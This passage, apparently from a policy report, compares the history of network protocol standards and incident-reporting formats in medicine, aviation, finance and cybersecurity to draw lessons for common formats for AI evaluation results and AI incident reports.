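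The panel of nine federal employees found that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. It recommended that agencies choose protocols according to cost, available products, the equipment they already had and the other systems they needed to reach, as well as a protocol's status as a standard. NIST published a summary (NIST 1994). Medin, by then lobbying openly, sent other engineers NIST's proposal to end the requirement that agencies specify GOSIP, and urged them to write in support (Medin 1994, *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*). NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) ended the requirement and named the IETF alongside ISO as a source of acceptable standards.

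Other governments also chose OSI. In 1992 NIST reported that the European Community had legislated for it and that Australia, Japan, Taiwan and the Nordic countries had adopted it. Britain, where the proposal for OSI had started, published its own GOSIP, as did Australia, Canada, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. In 1988 an international group formed to coordinate these profiles with the American one. There were at least seven national versions of a single international standard, because each government chose its own subset of the options. The same could happen to evaluation results if the Network's members agree on a broad template and leave the details to national guidance.

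European buyers chose TCP/IP while their governments still backed OSI. Crocker (2022), who managed engineers in the later 1980s at a company that sold both kinds of network software, writes in *GOSIP & compliance* that Europe was the centre of OSI advocacy but also a major source of the company's TCP/IP revenue. The official networks followed. In 1991 Dai Davies brought internet technology into EuropaNet, a Europe-wide network that its planners had designed for X.25. Davies favoured running the two protocol families side by side, which people in both camps regarded as heresy. He told the Internet Hall of Fame's *Protocol Wars* (2015) that a man at a seminar in Japan made obscene gestures at him throughout his talk.

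### The dispute of 1992

By 1992 TCP/IP was running short of addresses. Its 32-bit format allowed about 4.3 billion, but organisations received them in large blocks, so the supply was shrinking far faster than the number of connected computers would suggest. The tables that routers used to direct traffic were also becoming unwieldy. OSI addresses had 160 bits and a structure that kept those tables shorter. OSI's datagram protocol, CLNP, did the same job as IP, and NIST reported that a significant and growing part of the internet already carried it.

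Several leaders of the internet community recommended considering CLNP as a replacement for IP. At a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July, hundreds of engineers protested and, in Russell's words, "sacked their leaders for their heresy". Russell sees the episode as the classic example of a bias that led the community to reject technical ideas from OSI. Some insiders agree. A mailing-list contributor who signs as karl (2022) writes in *GOSIP & compliance* that the IETF's hostility meant good ideas were too often ignored.

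In a reply to Russell's article, in *OSI*, Crocker instead describes a vigorous and healthy debate in which CLNP was holding up well on technical merit, until the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw internet standards, met in Kobe and cut the debate short. In this account, the engineers rebelled against the procedure. Crocker adds that the board came close to being disbanded and that only personal respect for its members saved it. Both accounts could be partly right. Engineers who already disliked OSI may have been willing to consider CLNP on its merits until their leaders seemed to be imposing it, after which its OSI origin counted against it.

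The engineers defined their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996. By 2013 it carried about 1% of internet traffic. The installed base that had helped TCP/IP beat OSI was now slowing the adoption of IPv6.

### Which explanation holds up?

People who lived through the contest attribute TCP/IP's win to its working code, its free distribution, the subsidies behind it, its simplicity, timing, or OSI's committees. All of these factors favoured TCP/IP, so the outcome alone can't show how much each one mattered, but some episodes within the contest help separate their effects.

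*GOSIP & compliance* (Cole, 2022) quotes Craig Partridge, an internet engineer, as saying that "works beats does not work". He thinks OSI could have worked after some corrections, but TCP/IP already did. This explains very well why a network manager with a deadline in 1990 bought TCP/IP. But working code seems to have been necessary without being enough, because TCP/IP also beat rivals that worked. X.25 networks were in operation, and according to the Computer History Museum, IBM's SNA was the dominant protocol in large companies for decades. CLNP, which also lost, was running on part of the internet in 1992.

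TCP/IP also had an advantage over SNA because it belonged to no manufacturer and cost little or nothing. The low price depended on the subsidy, since American taxpayers had already paid for much of the software. But the US government supported OSI as well, by running workshops, building test systems and providing a gateway between the two protocol families. The difference seems to have been that the money for TCP/IP bought programs that a company could put straight into a product, while the money for OSI bought mostly specifications and ways to test whether other people's programs followed them. A government that wants other countries to use its format for evaluation results might therefore do better to pay for free software that writes the format than for more meetings about it.

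Russell blames OSI's failure mostly on its openness. Anyone with an interest could take part, including delegates with incompatible aims and some who wanted to delay the work. According to a summary of Russell's 2014 book, TCP/IP's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. Crocker, replying to that summary, objects that central funding did not mean central decisions, because the researchers were independent and had to be persuaded. Yet the IETF kept its rough consensus and open documents through the 1990s and still developed the delays Simcoe found, so these procedures were not enough to prevent them. TCP/IP's core was finished before many companies had money at stake in it, whereas OSI's delegates were defending their employers' products as early as the first meeting.

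Timing therefore mattered, but being first was not enough. The CCITT published X.25 four years before the Defense Department issued the TCP/IP standards, and X.25 still lost. OSI's backers also had several years when large customers wanted what OSI promised, but they did not deliver enough of it. The managers of the internet's government-subsidised backbone did not allow commercial traffic on it until 1992, so for most of the 1980s a business that wanted to exchange data with other companies had good reason to wait for OSI. Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers, moved its own network system to OSI in 1987.

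Simplicity is the weakest of the explanations when taken separately. It partly repeats the argument about committees, since OSI was complicated largely because its committees settled disputes by including what both sides wanted. TCP/IP's designers also saved effort by leaving out things that users later needed. In 1992, OSI's mail system could already carry many kinds of content, while TCP/IP's was only starting to. The simpler design also led to a shortage of addresses. A small format is easier to adopt, but adding a missing field once everyone uses it can take decades.

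OSI looked like a sensible choice in the mid-1980s. General Motors had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers with largely incompatible equipment, and OSI was expected to connect them. Cerf recalls that the National Research Council panel that recommended the change had judged TCP and its OSI counterpart to be essentially equivalent. OSI also gave ten countries a say, while TCP/IP's early designers answered to one country's military. Russell adds that the project taught a generation of network engineers who went on to found companies and advise governments. Some of OSI's delay came from consulting the people who would have to use the result. If the United States wrote an AI safety format alone, it would avoid that delay as TCP/IP did, by not giving other countries a say.

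A combination of several of these causes fits the evidence best. Subsidy produced free, working TCP/IP software while committee disputes delayed OSI. Network effects then added to TCP/IP's lead, and by 1990 buyers who followed the mandates would have had to give up a network that already reached the people they wanted to reach.

### Buyers and filers

OSI's failure shows that governments can't guarantee a common standard by endorsing it together, but one case can't establish that official standards usually lose. ARPA's 1983 switch to TCP/IP was as official as GOSIP, and it succeeded within a small network that ARPA controlled.

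Federal agencies could comply with GOSIP on paper while using other protocols, but a company that owes the European Commission an incident report doesn't have that option. The Commission is therefore closer to ARPA's position in 1983, and OSI's defeat is a poor guide to the future of incident forms.

Evaluation results are closer to the internet case. Testers choose software much as network managers chose protocols, often with a deadline and a limited budget. A free evaluation harness that already works could spread among the institutes before any committee finishes a standard.

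However, a mismatch between evaluations would be harder to notice than one between networks, because result files can load without an error even when testers have counted attempts differently.

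## Network standards that stalled, split or lived on through translation

TCP/IP's victory over OSI was more complete than most between network standards. IPv6, designed to replace the internet's original addressing system, took thirty years to reach half of Google's users. Gateways let internet mail and its OSI rival coexist for years, and web browsers still use a certificate format from OSI's directory project. In network management, two standards split the market. These other cases matter as much as TCP/IP's victory because rival formats for AI safety records may well last for years too.

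### IPv6 and the missing benefit

IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, four times as many as those of the original version, IPv4. A computer that runs only IPv4 can't address packets to an IPv6 computer or read packets from one, so the two can communicate only through a machine that handles both. Engineers looked for a protocol that was backward compatible with unmodified IPv4, but none proved workable, according to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), a post from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific.

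The first plan for moving to IPv6 appeared within a year of the protocol. Computers would run both IPv4 and IPv6 until everyone had IPv6, after which IPv4 could be retired. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, explains that websites and internet providers had little incentive to follow the plan. A website that added IPv6 in 2000 reached nobody new, because every visitor with IPv6 also had IPv4. It still needed an IPv4 address for everyone else, and its staff now had two systems to maintain.

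Farrell and Saloner described this waiting problem. *Architectural innovation* (2012) models such cases as a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. A cautious hunter who doubts the others therefore goes after the hare.

Network address translation (NAT) spread quickly. A home router with NAT needs only one public address for all the devices in the house. When a laptop sends a packet, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, assigns a port number to the connection, and records the private address and port number in a table so that it can pass the reply back to the laptop. Whoever installs such a router benefits at once without anyone else's cooperation, and *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) treats NAT as the standard example of easy adoption. The Internet Architecture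 Board recommended treating such fixes as temporary and warned that extending them would make the internet more dependent on them. The fixes also kept reducing the incentive to move to IPv6.

South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it, but Thaler judges that few of these measures were valuable enough to drive much deployment. Coordination among competitors worked better. If a large website turned on IPv6 before its rivals did, it could lose visitors with faulty IPv6 connections to those rivals. Many large sites therefore turned it on together on World IPv6 Day in 2011, planning to turn it off that night. Some found no problems and left it on. At World IPv6 Launch a year later, the goal was for content companies to enable IPv6 permanently and for large internet providers to enable it for at least 1% of their users.

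The share of Google users connecting over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%, according to Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026). Adoption was 73% in France and 72% in India, but 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. APNIC's worldwide estimate in April was lower, at 42%, probably because it weights each country by its number of internet users. IPv6's share of traffic can be lower still, and Bush's *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026) puts it at about 10% at a large exchange in Seattle. That figure probably understates IPv6 use, because content companies store copies of popular videos inside providers' networks and much of that traffic never crosses an exchange.

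IPv6 has spread slowly over thirty years, but APNIC does not consider it a failure. Companies that had invested in IPv4 had good reason to keep using it, while newcomers such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio found it cheaper to build on IPv6. Countries that have yet to write rules on AI incidents are in a similar position to Jio because they have no existing rules to replace.

### What a mail gateway loses

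In 1992 British Petroleum had eleven e-mail systems for some 33,000 users, joined by gateways that mostly linked pairs of systems. Jakobs's *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?* gives this as an example of the problem that X.400, OSI's mail standard, was meant to solve. Work began in 1978 on a backbone that would connect incompatible systems. The designers later decided to supply mail directly to users, who were already adopting cheaper office systems. The CCITT published standards only every four years, so in 1984 it issued an incomplete version rather than wait until 1988. Early products from different makers often couldn't exchange messages.

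Jakobs argues that X.400 caused its own failure, since it had no serious competitor at first. Partridge (2025), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 69, Issue 11*, recalls that an effective worldwide mail system already existed when work on X.400 was starting, around 1981. Several networks carried that mail by different methods but used one message format. They disagree partly about size, since the system Partridge describes worked but was still small. That system also shows that people can share a record format before they agree on how to transmit the records.

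Gateways between internet mail and X.400 worked by matching fields. *A Tutorial on Gatewaying between X.400 and Internet Mail* (Houttuin, 1993) lists the easy matches. For example, an internet message's "Subject", "To" and "Cc" lines became X.400's subject, primary recipients and copy recipients.

Other X.400 fields were instructions to the network. Suppose a company sends an offer by X.400 and sets noon on Friday as the latest delivery time. Within X.400, the network cancels the message if it can't deliver it by then. Under the gateway standard in *MIXER (Mime Internet X.400 Enhanced Relay)* (Kille, 1998), the gateway copies the deadline into a new line of the internet message. The recipient can read it there, but internet mail servers don't act on it, so the sender loses the guarantee and the offer may arrive on Monday.

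X.400's security labels had no internet equivalent. Confidential incident reports would raise a similar difficulty. A converter could copy the words "not for release" into a foreign authority's form, but the law that makes officials obey them would not apply there.

X.400 let a sender mark a request as critical. If a gateway could not honour that request, the sender received a notice that the message had not been delivered. The gateway ignored unsupported requests without the mark. A format for evaluation results could work the same way, so that a converter unable to carry over the number of attempts would reject the record instead of silently dropping that number.

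Losses add up when a message crosses several gateways. Kille warned that the service generally falls to the lowest common denominator. In its rules for Mail-11, another mail system, the Network Working Group warned that relaying a message through it could cause "a nearly complete loss of information". The rules therefore required gateways to put unmatched fields in the message body, where a person could at least read them.

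The gateways also needed a standard. Houttuin recalls that none of the early gateways was necessarily better than the others, but that they caused major problems simply because each converted messages differently. If a message went through one gateway and the reply through another, the same two people could appear under different addresses. Kille's standard replaced five earlier documents, the first from 1986. A hub for safety records would also need one set of conversion rules, because ten institutes writing their own converters would probably convert the same field differently.

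Gateways between X.400 and internet mail helped some users leave X.400 and let others keep it. Both Kille and Houttuin expected communities to need conversion while they changed systems. In 1993 Houttuin still thought the US Defense Department would move from internet mail to X.400, but the same gateways later helped users move from X.400 to internet mail. The rotary converter that David and Bunn describe had similarly eased the move away from direct current. Organisations that preferred X.400 could use gateways to reach everyone on the internet without switching. When Jakobs wrote, SITA, which runs communications for airlines, still used X.400 for all the industry's operational messages. Airlines probably had less reason to leave than most companies, since the partners they exchanged those messages with used X.400 too. Isode was still offering an X.400 gateway in 2023, and its *Evaluation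 Guide* (2023) describes how to set it up.

### The parts of OSI that survived

Early X.400 customers had to install a complete set of OSI protocols just to send mail. RFC 1006, an internet specification published in 1987, removed that requirement by letting OSI applications run over TCP/IP. TCP delivers a continuous stream of bytes, but OSI applications need separate blocks, so the software put a four-byte header in front of each block, giving its length, to let the receiving computer separate them. Crocker (2025), in *Why did TCP win?*, says that X.400 over TCP almost certainly used ISODE, a software package that implemented RFC 1006.

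This conversion lost almost nothing, because the lower layer carried bytes without having to interpret them. Mail gateways, however, had to convert meanings. Thaler concludes that software can often translate differences of syntax seamlessly, but differences of meaning "almost never". HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, formats messages completely differently from its predecessor but kept the same meanings, and it could spread while the old version stayed in use. If institutes agreed on what counts as an attempt, they could later replace the file format with modest effort.

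X.500, OSI's directory standard, was meant to be a worldwide phone book for computer networks. Its access protocol, DAP, needed the full OSI stack and was too heavy for most desktop computers. In 1993 engineers published the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP), which ran directly over TCP/IP. At first, an LDAP program sent a simplified request to a server, which translated it into DAP and queried an X.500 directory. Developers then wrote LDAP servers that stored the directory themselves, so the X.500 system was no longer necessary. GlobalSpec's *X.400 and SMTP* lists LDAP as the internet's counterpart to DAP. LDAP kept X.500's way of organising entries in a tree, so that structure remained in use after DAP fell out of use.

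X.509, another part of the X.500 family, survived almost whole. It defines a certificate that ties a name to a cryptographic key, and a browser checks one whenever it opens a secure website. Its designers wrote it for a worldwide directory that never appeared, but the certificate was useful without it. In 1999 the IETF published a profile that specified which X.509 options internet software should use. As with X.400, an issuer can mark an added field as critical, and software that doesn't recognise the field must reject the certificate.

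Even if a shared AI incident form fails, parts of it might stay in use, such as a common way to identify a model or a severity scale.

### SNMP and CMIP

In the late 1980s, network operators could choose between two protocols for detecting problems such as an overloaded router or a failed cable. The internet's Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP) represents a device as a list of numbered variables, such as the count of damaged packets, which a management program can read or change. OSI's Common Management Information Protocol (CMIP) represents each device as a set of objects, and a single command can act on every object that meets a given condition.

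In 1988 the Internet Activities Board recommended SNMP for the short term and a version of CMIP running over TCP/IP for the long term. To make the later change easy, it asked the developers of both to use the same definitions of what management software could measure. The two designs described equipment too differently for this to work, and in 1989 the board let them develop separately. By then manufacturers were already building SNMP into their products. SNMP became permanent on data networks, while telephone companies put CMIP into their management standards and used it for transmission equipment.

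The split probably lasted because few people needed to use both standards. A company running an office network had no reason to manage a telephone exchange, so each standard's network effect stayed within its own industry. Incident forms may divide along national lines for the same reason. The board's plan also shows the risk of starting with a simple template and hoping to switch to a thorough one later, since users may never find the thorough one worth the trouble.

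### What helps a protocol succeed

RFC 5218, by Thaler and Aboba, compares cases of this kind. They found that the most important factors at the start were meeting a real need and "incremental deployability", which means that early adopters benefit before the rest of the internet supports the protocol. When rivals were similar in both respects, free code and open specifications often made the difference. Good design mattered much less. For example, WEP, the first encryption method for Wi-Fi, had serious flaws but spread widely because it offered some security when nothing else did and each network's owner could turn it on independently.

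Room for extensions and the absence of a hard limit on size also help a protocol outgrow its original purpose. Thaler and Aboba advise waiting five to ten years before judging an average protocol a failure. The Network completed its first guidance document only in 2026, so slow adoption over the next year or two would be weak evidence of failure.

Thaler and Aboba's evidence is weakened by the fact that they chose the case studies themselves, a selection they describe as "sufficient to justify the conclusions". Statistical work provides a partial check because it includes many obscure protocols. McQuistin and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, used 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011 that experts had labelled as successfully deployed or not. Their fuller analysis, which covered 155 of these, linked success to adding value to other protocols and having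 no incumbent to displace. Protocols that needed changes only at the two ends of a connection did well, and those that might need changes across the whole internet did badly. With 48 features and a 10% significance threshold, about five would pass by chance, so no single result is secure, but the broad pattern agrees with Thaler and Aboba's conclusions.

Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015) found in *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* that backward compatibility was key to the success of extensions and new versions of protocols, but not of new protocols. The first common format for AI evaluations can therefore depart from existing formats more freely than any later version can.

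### Changing standards in stages

Thaler's RFC 8170 (2017) advises on moving from one standard to another. Planners can set a "flag day", when everyone switches at once, or let the old and new standards coexist. A flag day becomes impractical when many independent organisations are involved. Coexistence means paying for two systems, and the longer it lasts, the more the old one may spread. Thaler recommends that planners start from what people already use and explain what each party stands to gain. They should also set criteria for moving to the next phase, measure progress, provide a fallback and tell the people affected about the plan.

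For the Network's members, such a plan might mean publishing each evaluation result in both the old and the common format until, say, eight of the ten can read the common one. Without such a criterion, they could keep publishing both indefinitely. Thaler makes the same point about networks that run both versions of the internet protocol, since adopting a second technology doesn't mean abandoning the first.

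One of Thaler's case studies shows an easy way to start adopting a standard. Explicit Congestion Notification lets routers signal that they are overloaded before they start losing packets. Its first deployment, in the early 2000s, crashed some home routers and was halted. Later in the decade, makers of server software began to ship it in a passive mode, in which a server would use the feature if another computer requested it but would never initiate the request. Support among the million most popular websites rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Regulators could similarly accept, but not require, incident reports in a foreign format, provided the reports contained the information their own law requires.

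### Conditions for winning, stalling and splitting

The table scores the main cases on five features that recur in this history. The scores are rough judgements.

| Case | Gain for first adopter | Working software | Adoption in stages | Cost of translation | Enforced mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP on the ARPANET, 1983 | Continued access | Yes | No, one final date | Low and brief | Yes | Won |
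| IPv6 | Small | Yes, but uneven | Yes | Moderate and lasting | Rarely | Stalled, then spread slowly |
| X.400 | Small | Early products incompatible | Hard before RFC 1006 | High | No | Lost, but kept niches |
| LDAP | Large | Yes | Yes | Low | None | Replaced DAP |
| SNMP | Large | Yes | Yes, device by device | Moderate | None | Won on data networks |
| CMIP | Small outside telephone companies | Late | Hard | Moderate | By some telephone companies, as buyers | Kept telephone networks |

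Anyone scoring these cases already knows how they ended, and can easily find strengths in the winners and faults in the losers. Historians also tend to remember contests with a clear story. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* points to many protocols that failed despite a sound design and a well-grounded purpose. A few famous cases can't show how often that happens. The table is more useful for making predictions that later events could disprove.

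A format for safety records should become the common standard if the first authority to use it benefits before any other follows, if free software already produces records in it, and if staff can adopt it without giving up their old system. Most institutes would then be using it by about 2031, five years after the Network's first guidance. If a format had all these advantages and still hadn't spread beyond the country that produced it by 2036, this prediction would be wrong. A body that can cut off everyone who refuses the format, as ARPA could, may not need to let staff switch gradually.

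A new format is likely to stall when it becomes useful only after others adopt it and a workaround keeps the existing arrangements bearable. Governments endorsing the format and software being able to produce it, while officials still ask for the old one, would suggest a stall. Rapid adoption without a new benefit, shortage, deadline or enforced rule would count against this prediction.

A split between two groups lasts only if each exchanges most of its records among its own members, each has software or laws tied to its own format, and translating between the formats loses something one group needs. The formats should then diverge as each group adds fields the other lacks. This prediction would be wrong if two such groups merged their formats while still exchanging few records with each other.

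## Shared report formats in medicine, aviation, finance and cybersecurity

Drug companies, airlines, banks and software makers all report failures to public bodies, often because the law requires it. All four fields have tried to make these reports usable in more than one country. Their experience is more relevant to AI incident reports than the history of network protocols is.

### Nine American industries

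People who want to design AI incident reporting have already begun to borrow from such fields. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, selected nine safety-critical industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From the literature on these industries and on AI governance, they drew up seven features on which reporting systems differ:

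- the goal of the system
- who files reports and who receives them
- the type of incident
- how close the event came to causing harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

They then picked individual systems from the nine industries and classified each one by these features.

This method can show which designs are common, but it is weaker evidence of which ones work, because Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries whose reporting was already robust. Every case is American, so the method can't show whether a record made in one country is useful in another.

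The same design for a confidential reporting system, run by the same agency, succeeded in US aviation but failed on US railways. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had its system for aviation staff since 1975, and the space agency NASA runs it. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, it removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports. The US railway regulator copied the model and also hired NASA, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought the system was ineffective.

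Like NASA, most AI safety institutes can't fine the companies that share information with them. But Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would work for AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models, and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

They also found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because a company that expects a penalty has little reason to volunteer information. A country that wants both may therefore need two systems, and perhaps two formats, even if it never exchanges records with other countries. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

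### Drug side effects

Medicine has the oldest electronic format of the four, E2B. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded in 1990. Each E2B report describes what happened to one patient. It identifies the person reporting, the patient, the suspected drug and the reaction, which are the minimum for a report to the EU's database. It can also give the dose, the reason for taking the drug, the dates, the outcome and a written account.

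E2B specifies where the reaction goes in the file, and a separate dictionary, MedDRA, provides the term for it. Before MedDRA appeared in the late 1990s, American, Japanese and European regulators used different dictionaries. MedDRA arranges terms in five levels. For example, "feeling queasy" falls under "nausea", then "nausea and vomiting symptoms", "gastrointestinal signs and symptoms" and finally "gastrointestinal disorders". Each term has a number that is the same in every language, so an official in London can search for a reaction that someone coded in Tokyo. A permanent organisation publishes a new version twice a year and charges companies a subscription that rises with their revenue.

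Adoption of the file format has been slow. ICH endorsed the first E2B guideline in July 1997 and modified it in November 2000. It reached final agreement on the current version, E2B(R3), in November 2012. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the guide to that version in February 2014 but didn't accept reports on marketed drugs in it until January 2024. The EU made the version compulsory in June 2022. The FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) makes it compulsory in the United States from 1 October 2026, almost fourteen years after ICH's final agreement. The US requirement covers only companies that send files through the FDA's electronic gateway. Companies without the necessary software can use a web portal instead.

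National law requires companies to report and lets the regulator choose the electronic format, so each regulator could also set its own pace.

The new version records whether each reaction was serious, whereas the old one recorded this only for the case as a whole. Suppose a patient had a rash and liver failure, and only the liver failure was serious. Software can easily convert the new record to the old format by marking the whole case as serious. It can't recover the detail when converting an old record to the new format, because the old record doesn't show which reaction was serious. ICH publishes files for converting between the two versions, and the EU has issued its own editions with regional requirements added.

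E2B leaves room for such additions. The FDA (2024) calls its own extra fields "non-harmonized", and they include the patient's ethnicity and the American application number of the trial in which a reaction occurred. Even the common core has a field that depends on national rules, which records whether the case meets the local criteria for urgent reporting. Reports of the same death to two regulators can therefore have different answers in that field and both be correct.

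VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, collects adverse event reports from more than 170 countries. According to *Data-Driven Identification of Factors That Influence the Quality of Adverse Event Reports*, it accepts three formats: two versions of E2B and an older format. VigiBase works as a hub, but after decades it still has to accept more than one format.

Many of the records are incomplete. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) examined 290,079 reports on three classes of diabetes drug. Only 30% of the American and Canadian reports had an entry in every field checked, compared with 40% of the British and 51% of the Danish ones. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the American and Canadian databases publish seven of the fields and the British and Danish ones only five. The British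 and Danish reports therefore had fewer fields that could be blank. None of the four databases publishes the time between taking the drug and the reaction, although the reporting forms ask for it.

Because of that gap, Dedefo and colleagues could not use the standard completeness score developed for VigiBase. The score starts at 1 and falls with each missing item. A missing time to onset multiplies it by 0.5 and a missing age by 0.7, so a report missing both can score at most 0.35. Reports that score at least 0.8 count as well documented.

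Christ, Dubrall and colleagues (2026), in *Vigi4Eudra-score*, adapted this score to EudraVigilance, the EU's database, and tried it on about 15,000 reports. Their four sets of reports had average scores between 0.41 and 0.59. For three of the sets, they also looked up the same cases in VigiBase, and the two scores differed by 0.3 or more in only 5% to 7% of them. Some detail is lost, such as the age group when the exact age is unknown, which VigiBase extracts show and EudraVigilance extracts don't. The comparison also excludes the 14% to 46% of each set that the researchers couldn't find in VigiBase by identifier. In the cases they did find, information was missing mostly because reporters had left it out, and much less because the databases differ.

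The gaps are larger in some countries than in others. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* (Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn, 2023) found that the 8,438 reports the country's regulator received in 2017 had an average completeness score of 0.456, and that only 11.3% were well documented. *Quality of Reports on Drug Toxicity in Eudravigilance* rates cases from outside the European Economic Area as generally poorer than those from inside it. A small AI safety institute that adopts a thorough foreign form may end up with many blank fields.

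### Aviation accidents and occurrences

In aviation, countries share codes and, at least for the most serious events, the criteria for what must be reported. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules in an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The annex defines an accident as, roughly, an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. It also covers serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable but didn't happen.

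The country that investigates an aircraft accident must send ICAO a report, except for accidents to the lightest aircraft. Investigators code the report in ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting), a system ICAO has run since the 1970s. ADREP lists the permitted answers for matters such as the phase of flight and the kind of event. "Runway excursion", for instance, means that an aircraft veered off the runway or overran its end.

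From the 1990s, the European Commission's research centre built these codes into ECCAIRS, free software that national authorities could use to store and exchange occurrence reports. A 2003 directive required EU members to collect and share such reports, and a 2014 regulation required their databases to be compatible with both ECCAIRS and ADREP. The reports now go into a central European repository. Authorities had working software before the law required compatibility, a sequence that had also favoured TCP/IP over OSI.

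Aviation reporting below the level of a serious incident still varies by region. The EU requires staff to report the occurrences on its list, generally within 72 hours. The United States has a different list, along with the FAA's voluntary programmes. ICAO also lets countries declare departures from its standards.

Even with common codes, authorities in two European countries could agree that an event was a runway excursion and still rate its risk by different methods. The EU eventually wrote a common risk classification scheme, which authorities have had to use since January 2023, about twenty years after the directive.

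Evidence on how completely aviation incidents are reported is encouraging but narrow. Wei and Heim cite a US study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most of these reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. The study covers one kind of event in one country, so it doesn't show whether investigators in different countries would code the same accident the same way.

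### Bank failures and the FIRE format

Finance got a common format much later. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published one in April 2025 for operational incidents, such as a cyberattack on a bank or a failed software update that stops its payments. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) lists 87 items of information, from the name of the bank to the cause of the incident and the lessons drawn from it. Authorities may leave out 39 of them. The format sets no deadlines and doesn't define which incidents a bank must report.

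An authority can adopt FIRE in part, rename fields to suit its language, or make optional items compulsory. But if it wants full alignment, it should include all 48 essential items and add none of its own, because local additions make reporting in several countries laborious. E2B, by contrast, allows regional fields. FIRE's rule protects the common format better, but an authority whose law requires an extra item can't follow it.

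Regulators and companies took 18 months to develop FIRE. They judged that more than 80% of the items would need little or moderate effort to design, and held several rounds of workshops on the rest. They found no common list of institution types. They considered and rejected existing international classifications, and many countries had already written their own categories into law. The format therefore has the bank enter the name of a classification and the bank's category within it. Software in any country can read both entries, but an official who doesn't know the foreign classification won't learn much from them.

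FIRE also has fields for reports that one authority forwards to another. If a bank reports to authority A and A forwards the report to authority B, the form shows that B received it from A rather than directly from the bank. A must first check that it is allowed to share the information, and B needs measures to protect it. Any exchange of AI incident reports among governments would need something similar.

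The sixteen organisations that answered the FSB's consultation broadly supported the format's aims, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2025). The FSB can't make anyone use the format, but regulators in at least three countries had taken it up within 16 months. Singapore put key elements of FIRE into the template that financial institutions have had to use since 1 February 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026). In August 2026 India's securities regulator, SEBI (2026), aligned its reporting portal with the format. Its circular, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *Alignment of SEBI's Cyber Incident Reporting Portal with FIRE Format* (2026), keeps India's existing deadlines of 6 hours for reporting by email and 24 hours for reporting through the portal.

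Britain's three financial regulators have combined parts of FIRE with their own requirements. They will share one form from 18 March 2027, according to *PS26/2* (2026), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The form uses FIRE's definitions of an open, resolved and closed incident, its list of ways an incident can be discovered, and its severity scale, as the FCA's *Summary of the changes to the Reporting Fields Document post-consultation* sets out. But a firm gives its reason for reporting by choosing among risks to the regulators' own legal objectives, such as protecting insurance policyholders or the integrity of the market. The form also has a field for whether the report is a notification under Britain's Payment Services Regulations, which looks like the kind of local addition that FIRE advises against.

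*PS7/26* (2026), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), records that some firms asked for fixed thresholds in line with the EU's. The PRA refused, saying that the same incident can affect firms very differently. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority also told firms not to report near misses. This limits what the regulators can learn from the reports, because near misses are usually far more common than incidents that cause harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody.

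The severity scale that Britain took from FIRE measures how a firm responds. An incident is rated low if ordinary operational teams can deal with it, medium if the firm starts its crisis procedures, and high if its most senior crisis managers take charge. Two banks with identical failures could file different ratings if one calls its executives sooner. AI developers would be at least as likely to differ in this way, since they have had less time to settle which incidents should go to senior staff.

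### Software flaws and the scare of 2025

Cybersecurity's most successful common format consists of little more than an identifier for each security flaw. In the 1990s, makers of security tools gave their own names to the same flaws, so a customer with two scanners couldn't easily tell whether they had found the same flaw or two different ones. In 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of these identifiers. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in a widely used logging program that let attackers take over servers around the world in late 2021. Each record also includes a short description, the affected products and some references.

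Several hundred organisations, many of them software companies, now assign CVE numbers under common rules, though no treaty requires them to. A company that fixes a flaw publishes the flaw's CVE number because its customers' tools search by that number. This is one of the clearest examples of a network effect in safety reporting.

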